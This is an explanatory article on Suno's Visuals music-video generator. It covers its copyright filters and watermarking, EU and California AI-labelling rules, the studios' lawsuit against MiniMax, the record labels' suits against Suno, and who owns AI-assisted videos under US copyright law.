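In June 2026, Brody said that Suno had more copyright safeguards than traditional music software, according to Interspace Music's *Suno CPO Details Platform Integrity Measures Amid Licensing Talks*. That is probably true, but recording software doesn't need safeguards against generating celebrities because it doesn't generate them. The number of safeguards is also weak evidence of how well they work. Developments Today's *Copyright Filters Are Meeting Their Hardest Test* reports that The Verge got close imitations of well-known songs past Suno's music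 filters.

That result doesn't carry over directly to Visuals, which has new filters for text and images. A fair test of Visuals would need forbidden requests as well as legitimate ones that resemble them, since a filter that blocks everything would do perfectly on the forbidden ones alone. It would also need to be fairly large. Even if Suno blocked all 300 forbidden requests in a test, the true failure rate could be about 1 per cent, because

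0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a filter that fails once in a hundred attempts would still have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect result.

### Watermarks in the sound and the picture

Shulman's August post also announced that Suno would start watermarking its songs within weeks and would make fingerprints that let other companies recognise them. According to Gizmodo's *AI Music Startup Suno Is Adding a Watermark to Songs*, the main target seems to be streaming fraud, in which people upload huge numbers of AI songs and have bots play them to collect royalties. A North Carolina man pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million this way.

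Suno made the announcement about a week after losing a copyright case in Germany. MusicRadar's *We have “a clear set of principles* treats it as an attempt to limit damage to the company's reputation. That may be right, but watermarks can be useful whatever Suno's motive was.

Brody promises that clips made with Visuals will have an embedded watermark before anyone can share them outside Suno. He doesn't name the technology, say who can read the watermark, or say whether it is in the picture, the sound or both.

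A simple version for pictures makes some pixels very slightly brighter and others very slightly darker, following a secret pattern. To look for the mark, the software compares the picture with the pattern:

score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ xᵢwᵢ

Here n is the number of pixels, xᵢ is how much brighter pixel i is than the average, and wᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on the pattern. The bright and dark parts of the picture mostly cancel out, so the score is close to zero unless a watermark shifts every pixel's contribution slightly in the same direction.

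A frame of 768 by 768 pixels has 589,824 of them. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, the score for an unmarked frame will typically miss zero by about

50 ÷ √589,824 ≈ 0.065

If the watermark changes each pixel by one level, a marked frame scores about 1. The software would almost certainly detect this change, even though viewers wouldn't see it.

Compression makes this harder because it removes faint detail, which is what a watermark consists of. If only a fifth of the pattern survives, the score falls to about 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 would then catch about 94 per cent of marked frames, but it would also flag about 6 per cent of unmarked ones. Unlike a single image, a video has many frames to average. Averaging ten that differ enough from one another reduces the typical error to about 0.02 and makes false alarms rarer than one in a million.

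Newer systems often use neural networks to hide and read the mark, but they have the same trade-off between missed marks and false alarms. Shulman describes Suno's audio tools as durable and resistant to tampering but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Results for audio also wouldn't show how well a mark in the picture survives.

A watermark is good evidence that a file went through the company's software. It doesn't show whether the video is deceptive, who owns it, or how much of it AI made. A real photograph that someone animates with Visuals gets a watermark too. A missing watermark doesn't show that a video is real, since the video may come from another generator or the mark may not have survived.

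### After someone reports a clip

Suno's Trust and Safety team investigates misuse that the company detects or that users report. It can remove the content, restrict the account or, in the worst cases, close it. A first offence may lead only to a warning. Shulman says that Suno refers some cases to the authorities. Copyright owners can send takedown requests.

These steps work best while a clip is only on Suno. If the user has already posted it on TikTok, removing Suno's copy leaves the TikTok copy online, and the person in the clip has to complain to TikTok as well. A watermark could help show where the clip came from, but only if TikTok or the person complaining can read it.

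### Rules on labelling AI video

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. Suno therefore has to mark videos from Visuals, at least if it offers the tool in the EU, as Hans's report for Dutch readers suggests it does.

The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, while those already on the market had until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Visuals came out in November, so it had no grace period. The grace period for Suno's older song generators has now ended.

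Shulman wrote in August that artists and platforms should decide what to disclose, but the AI Act requires Suno to include the hidden mark whether or not the artist wants it. The artist may still be free to decide whether to put a visible label on the video.

That freedom doesn't cover deepfakes, which people who publish them must label clearly, as SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) notes. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. A realistic video of a band playing to a full stadium where it has never performed is probably a deepfake, but the painted animation of a woman on a platform isn't. For obviously artistic or fictional work, the Act allows a label that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment, such as a line in the credits. Purely personal,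 non-professional use is exempt from the labelling duty.

The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The percentage applies only above €500 million in turnover, so at the $300 million a year that Suno had reached in February, the limit would be €15 million.

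The European Commission published a code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Brody's launch post doesn't mention the code.

California has a similar law for AI services with more than a million monthly users. It requires them to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that lets the public check for it. In 2025 the state postponed the law's start to 2 August 2026. Such a tool would let the public read Suno's watermark, but Brody doesn't mention one.

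In March 2024, YouTube began requiring uploaders to disclose AI content that viewers could mistake for a real person, place or event, with an exception for clearly unrealistic material such as animation. TikTok also requires labels on realistic AI content, and in May 2024 it began adding some labels automatically when a file carries standard information about its origin. Under YouTube's rule, the musician with the stadium video has to disclose that it is AI-generated when uploading it, even if Suno has already watermarked the file.

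## Copyright disputes and rights in the finished video

A music video made with Visuals raises three copyright questions: whether MiniMax and Suno trained their models lawfully, whether the clip copies someone else's work, and who may own or sell the finished video. A model trained unlawfully could still make clips that copy no one's work. In the United States, most unedited clips from Visuals probably have no copyright owner, even if they copy no one's work.

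Warner Music Group, which has licensed music to Suno, is a separate company from Warner Bros. Discovery, which is suing MiniMax. Suno's deal with Warner Music therefore gives it no rights to characters such as Batman or Bugs Bunny. Universal Music Group and the Universal film studio are also separate companies.

### The film studios' case against MiniMax

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax over its image and video service, Hailuo AI, in a federal court in California on 16 September 2025. MiniMax released H3 more than ten months later. Disney Enterprises' *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) alleges that MiniMax copied the studios' films and programmes for training and that Hailuo then made new copies of their characters for customers.

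As evidence, the studios put screenshots from Hailuo next to their own characters. The prompts "Minions", "Kung Fu Panda" and "The Boss Baby" were enough to produce those characters, and other prompts asked for Scooby-Doo in a dark warehouse or Rick and Morty in their spaceship. The results often included costumes and backgrounds that the prompts hadn't mentioned.

The evidence about training is less direct. The studios argue convincingly that a model that reliably draws Shrek must have learned from copies of Shrek. But the screenshots don't show which works MiniMax used or how it got them. The copies could have been trailers, posters or fan videos as well as whole films, though copying those might infringe too.

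The studios also rely on MiniMax's advertising of Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". A paid Instagram post showed someone typing a request for Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park, and then the resulting video. Hailuo already blocked violence and nudity, so the studios argue that MiniMax could have blocked their characters too. They sent MiniMax a letter about this on 27 August 2025 and sued 20 days later.

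They want a court order to stop the infringement, and either their losses and MiniMax's profits or up to $150,000 for each work. The second kind of damages depends on the number of works, not the number of videos. For 200 works, the maximum would be

200 × $150,000 = $30 million

whether customers made a hundred videos of them or a million.

MiniMax denied the allegations in a document for its Hong Kong share listing, according to MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). A detailed defence followed on 13 April 2026. Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology, the Chinese company that does business as MiniMax, argued that the court had no authority over it because it hadn't directed any activity at the United States. AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026) lists four further arguments from Nanonoble, the Singapore company that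 offers Hailuo:

- The studios hadn't shown that they registered copyrights in the characters, as opposed to the films and programmes.
- The training took place in China, beyond the reach of US copyright law.
- The studios' own lawyers made 52 of the sample videos, and owners can't infringe their own copyright.
- Nanonoble neither encouraged customers to infringe nor designed the service for it, so the Supreme Court's recent decision in the *Cox* case protected it from liability for what they did.

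The argument about the lawyers' videos is clever but doesn't cover all the evidence. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026) quotes a copyright lawyer who points out that the complaint also includes videos from ordinary subscribers. The lawyers' videos can still help show what Hailuo could do, even if a court doesn't count them as infringements.

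Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case on 22 May 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), he found that an application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark was enough of a connection with the United States. He also accepted that copyright can protect a distinctive character as well as the film it appears in. In his view, the sample videos made it plausible that Hailuo readily produced infringing images, and the advertising supported the claim that the companies encouraged customers to infringe.

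The ruling lets the case continue, but the studios still have to prove infringement. At this stage, a judge asks only whether the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if the facts they allege were true. According to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026), Blumenfeld wrote that the studios "plausibly allege" widespread infringement. MiniMax can still produce evidence about where it trained its models.

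On 26 August, MiniMax (2026) told investors that intellectual property cases against some of its subsidiaries were continuing and that it couldn't predict the outcome. It didn't name the studios, but the description fits their case. MiniMax hadn't set aside any money for damages, which reflects this uncertainty and doesn't mean it expects to win. It had $931 million in cash at the end of June, so it could survive a fairly large award. An order to stop offering its video models in the United States might do more lasting harm.

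The studios have brought a similar case against Midjourney, an American company that generates images and video. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 into online storage that the studios' lawyers control. A similar order against MiniMax could reveal what Hailuo was trained on, but it might not cover H3, and getting the data out of China could be difficult.

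### What the case could mean for Suno

Suno isn't a defendant, and the studios sued before H3 existed, so any consequences for Suno can only be inferred. Even if the studios win, Suno won't automatically owe them anything.

The greatest risk comes from the studios' argument that a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. If a court accepted this for H3, Suno might be making new copies of those works each time it installed the weights on a server. If the server was in the United States, Suno couldn't rely on the defence that the training took place in China. Its agreement with MiniMax wouldn't help either, because MiniMax can't give Suno permission to copy Disney's films.

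Suno would have a stronger legal position than MiniMax in a dispute over the clips themselves. Its filters and its prompt guide, which avoids naming films, make it hard to argue that Suno encourages infringement. However, a company can infringe directly without intending to, so good filters wouldn't necessarily protect Suno from liability if a clip of Elsa got through. Suno could argue that the user made the copy, but Suno's computers would have generated it.

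The case could also disrupt Visuals even if Suno is not a party to it, because a settlement or court order might stop MiniMax from supporting H3 or licensing its successor. Suno could probably continue for a while with the weights it has, or fine-tune another company's model. Suno's agreement with MiniMax may specify who pays if a studio sues, but neither company has published the agreement.

Users are also responsible for their own videos. Copyright protects particular expression but not general ideas or styles, so nobody owns the idea of a woman in a yellow raincoat on a railway platform. If she also has short blue hair and carries a doll with buttons for eyes, she starts to look like Coraline from the animated film. The user would then risk a copyright claim, even if the prompt never mentioned the film and Suno's filters let the clip through.

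US law prohibits getting around some technical protections whether or not the copying that follows is lawful, so how a company obtained its training videos can be a separate legal problem. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that a judge has let YouTube creators continue a case accusing ByteDance of getting around YouTube's protections to download millions of videos. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports a similar decision about Runway, an American video company. MiniMax hasn't disclosed where H3's training videos came from, so outsiders can't tell whether H3 has this problem.

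### The record companies' cases against Suno

Suno has admitted much more about how it trained its song models than MiniMax has about how it trained its video models. Universal, Sony and Warner's record companies sued Suno in June 2024 for copying their recordings to train its models, and Universal and Sony are still suing. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno admits that it trained its models on millions of recordings and that it took training audio from YouTube with the downloading program YT-DLP.

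Suno argues that its copying of recordings was fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Suno's best argument is that it used the recordings to find statistical patterns, not to play them to anyone. The record companies can answer that Suno copied whole recordings and used them to build a service that competes with their music.

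The disagreement about the market is especially hard to resolve. A new Suno ballad may copy no particular song but still take listeners from human singers. This does little damage to Suno's defence if a court counts only sales lost to copies of the originals, but Suno's success becomes evidence against it if the court also counts competition from new songs.

Suno also accuses the record companies of copyright misuse, which means using a copyright to gain control beyond what the law grants. If this defence succeeded, the companies couldn't enforce the copyrights until the misuse ended.

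On 18 September 2026, Universal and Sony's record companies filed a second case against Suno over 60,202 more recordings. The first case involves about 560. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains that the judge had told the companies to file a parallel case instead of adding the new recordings to the first.

The number of recordings matters because US law normally allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If every recording counts as a separate work, the range for the second case is

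60,202 × $750 ≈ $45 million

60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9.0 billion

The maximum damages are well above Suno's $5.4 billion valuation. Even the limit for infringement that wasn't wilful, about $1.8 billion, is six times Suno's annual recurring revenue in February. The actual amount could be far lower, partly because a court may treat an album as one work. If Suno wins on fair use, it will owe nothing for training, but it could still owe damages for getting around YouTube's protections.

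In June, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) predicted a ruling on fair use that summer, but the court hadn't issued one by the end of October. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second case until the judge rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A pause would save Suno the expense of arguing over 60,000 recordings before knowing whether its main defence works.

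Suno has already lost a court case in Germany to GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. In *Humans 1, AI 0*, Green (2026) calls the ruling a landmark win for human musicians. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, but it shows why Suno can't resolve its copyright disputes by settling with record companies alone. A song usually has one copyright in the recording and another in the melody and lyrics, often owned by different companies.

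### Suno's deals with Warner Music and BMG

Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025 and agreed to license its music. Suno promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026, and Warner's artists can choose whether to allow the use of their names, voices and likenesses. The deal also introduced Suno's limits on song downloads. By the time Suno released v6 in September 2026, BMG, a German record company and music publisher, had joined as a partner.

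Suno's licences improve its legal position, but they don't prove that v6 is free of unlicensed music. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reported the move to licensed music when v6 came out. Nine days later, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reported the record companies' claim that Suno had found a roundabout way to train v6 on their music. If a court decides that indirect use of unlicensed works can count as infringement, companies that build on other companies' models may also be at legal risk. That could include Suno for its use of H3, although a court might treat that case differently.

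The licences cover Suno's use of music for its own models and features. They don't give Visuals users permission to use any Warner song in a video. Someone who wants to make a video for a famous recording still has to ask the owners of the recording and the composition.

Musicians may not automatically benefit from these deals either. Tech Times reports that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over money from AI settlements. A company that owns a recording can still owe a share of the income to the people who played on it.

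### Selling a video under Suno's terms

Coverage in launch week did not make clear who owns a Visuals clip or whether users may sell it. Suno's rules for songs are clearer and allow commercial use only on paid plans.

Permission to sell a song is different from owning it. Under its 2025 terms, Suno transferred to subscribers whatever rights it had in the songs they made during a paid subscription. After the Warner settlement, however, Suno told subscribers on a help page that they had commercial rights but generally weren't considered the owners. These statements can both be true because Suno can transfer only the rights it has. If a song has no copyright, Suno has none to transfer, but it can still promise not to object when the user sells the song.

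Suno could apply the same rules to Visuals, but users shouldn't assume it does. Commercial rights could depend on the subscription, the pack of Visual credits or both. A musician who plans to sell a video should check the terms in force when they make the clips and save a copy of those terms.

Selling the video also requires commercial rights in the song. Someone who made a song on the free plan and later bought Visual credits might have permission to sell the pictures but not the music. The safest approach is to make both the song and the video on a paid plan and get written confirmation from Suno that the plan covers commercial use of Visuals.

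A musician probably can't make one of Suno's original characters the exclusive face of a band, because many users can put the same character in their videos. A character that the musician draws and uploads is a better choice.

### What US copyright protects

US copyright protects work by human authors, including work they make with AI if they contribute enough of the expression themselves. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that with current technology, a prompt alone doesn't give the user enough control over the result to count as its author.

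The Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for an artist. If a client asks for a painting of a woman on a platform, the artist still decides on her face, her posture and the shape of every shadow. The client contributed an idea, which copyright doesn't protect. A prompt leaves similar details to the model.

Longer prompts and repeated attempts don't necessarily change this. The artist Jason Allen reported using at least 624 prompts and revisions to make a picture with Midjourney, but the Office refused to register it unless he excluded the generated material. He challenged the refusal in court in 2024. Choosing the better of two generated versions also isn't enough by itself, since the user didn't control the details of either one.

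A photographer usually has more control than someone writing a prompt, because the photographer decides exactly where to point the camera and when to take the picture, and can predict the result fairly well. The Office's approach can still seem unfair to someone who spends a whole day on a prompt, since a photographer gets copyright after pressing a button and doesn't control every leaf in a landscape either. The argument for protecting prompts will become stronger if future tools follow instructions much more precisely, and the Office left room to change its conclusion.

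Three kinds of human contribution can already qualify for protection:

- Writing, drawings or other material that the user made and that remains recognisable in the result.
- Creative changes that the user makes to generated material.
- A creative selection and arrangement of generated pieces.

US courts have confirmed that copyright requires a human author, but they haven't decided how much that person must contribute. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. Because Thaler named no human author, the case doesn't settle whether a musician who writes detailed prompts and edits the results can claim copyright.

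### An example: one song and twenty clips

Suppose a musician writes the lyrics to the song about the last train, uses Suno to generate the music, and makes a video from twenty clips. She writes the prompts, picks one version of each clip, and decides the order and the cuts. She also uploads her own drawing of the woman in the raincoat as a reference.

| Part of the video | Likely US copyright protection |
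|---|---|
| Lyrics | Yes, because she wrote them |
| Melody, instruments and voice | Probably none, because Suno generated them |
| Her drawing | Yes, including any parts still recognisable in the clips |
| Everything else in the individual clips | Probably none |
| Selection, order and cuts | Yes, if her choices are creative enough |

Her protection is strong against someone who uploads the whole video to another channel, because they copy her lyrics, drawing and editing. It is also fairly strong against someone who makes a different video for the same song, since that video still contains her lyrics. But someone could probably use a silent shot of the train in an advertisement. She would have little legal basis for objecting if her drawing isn't visible and the advertisement doesn't copy her sequence of shots.

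The musician's editing may get less protection than might be expected from the number of clips, because lip sync largely determines where the singing shots go. She has more freedom in using shots of the train, the rain and the empty platform, and in deciding when to show the singer. These choices are better evidence of creative arrangement than putting twenty singing clips in the order of the lyrics.

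She could strengthen her position by doing more of the work outside the generator. She might sing the song herself, write the melody, or paint over parts of the clips. Recording her own vocals would give her rights in that performance, but not in a generated backing track. Asking Visuals to change the coat from yellow to red would help much less, since the software would still determine how the coat was drawn.

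If she registers the video, she has to tell the Copyright Office about any substantial AI-generated material and exclude it from her claim. She could claim the lyrics, the drawing and the arrangement of the clips. If the video is an American work, she would normally have to register it before she could sue for infringement. Registering within three months of publication also preserves her right to ask for damages without proving how much money she lost. Drafts of the lyrics, the original drawing and saved versions of the edit would help show what she made herself.

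Someone who makes a video with Suno Visuals can sell it without owning copyright in every part of it, if Suno's terms allow the sale and nothing in the video infringes someone else's rights. If a record company or advertiser wants exclusive rights, the seller can promise not to license the video to anyone else, but can't guarantee that nobody else will use the generated clips.
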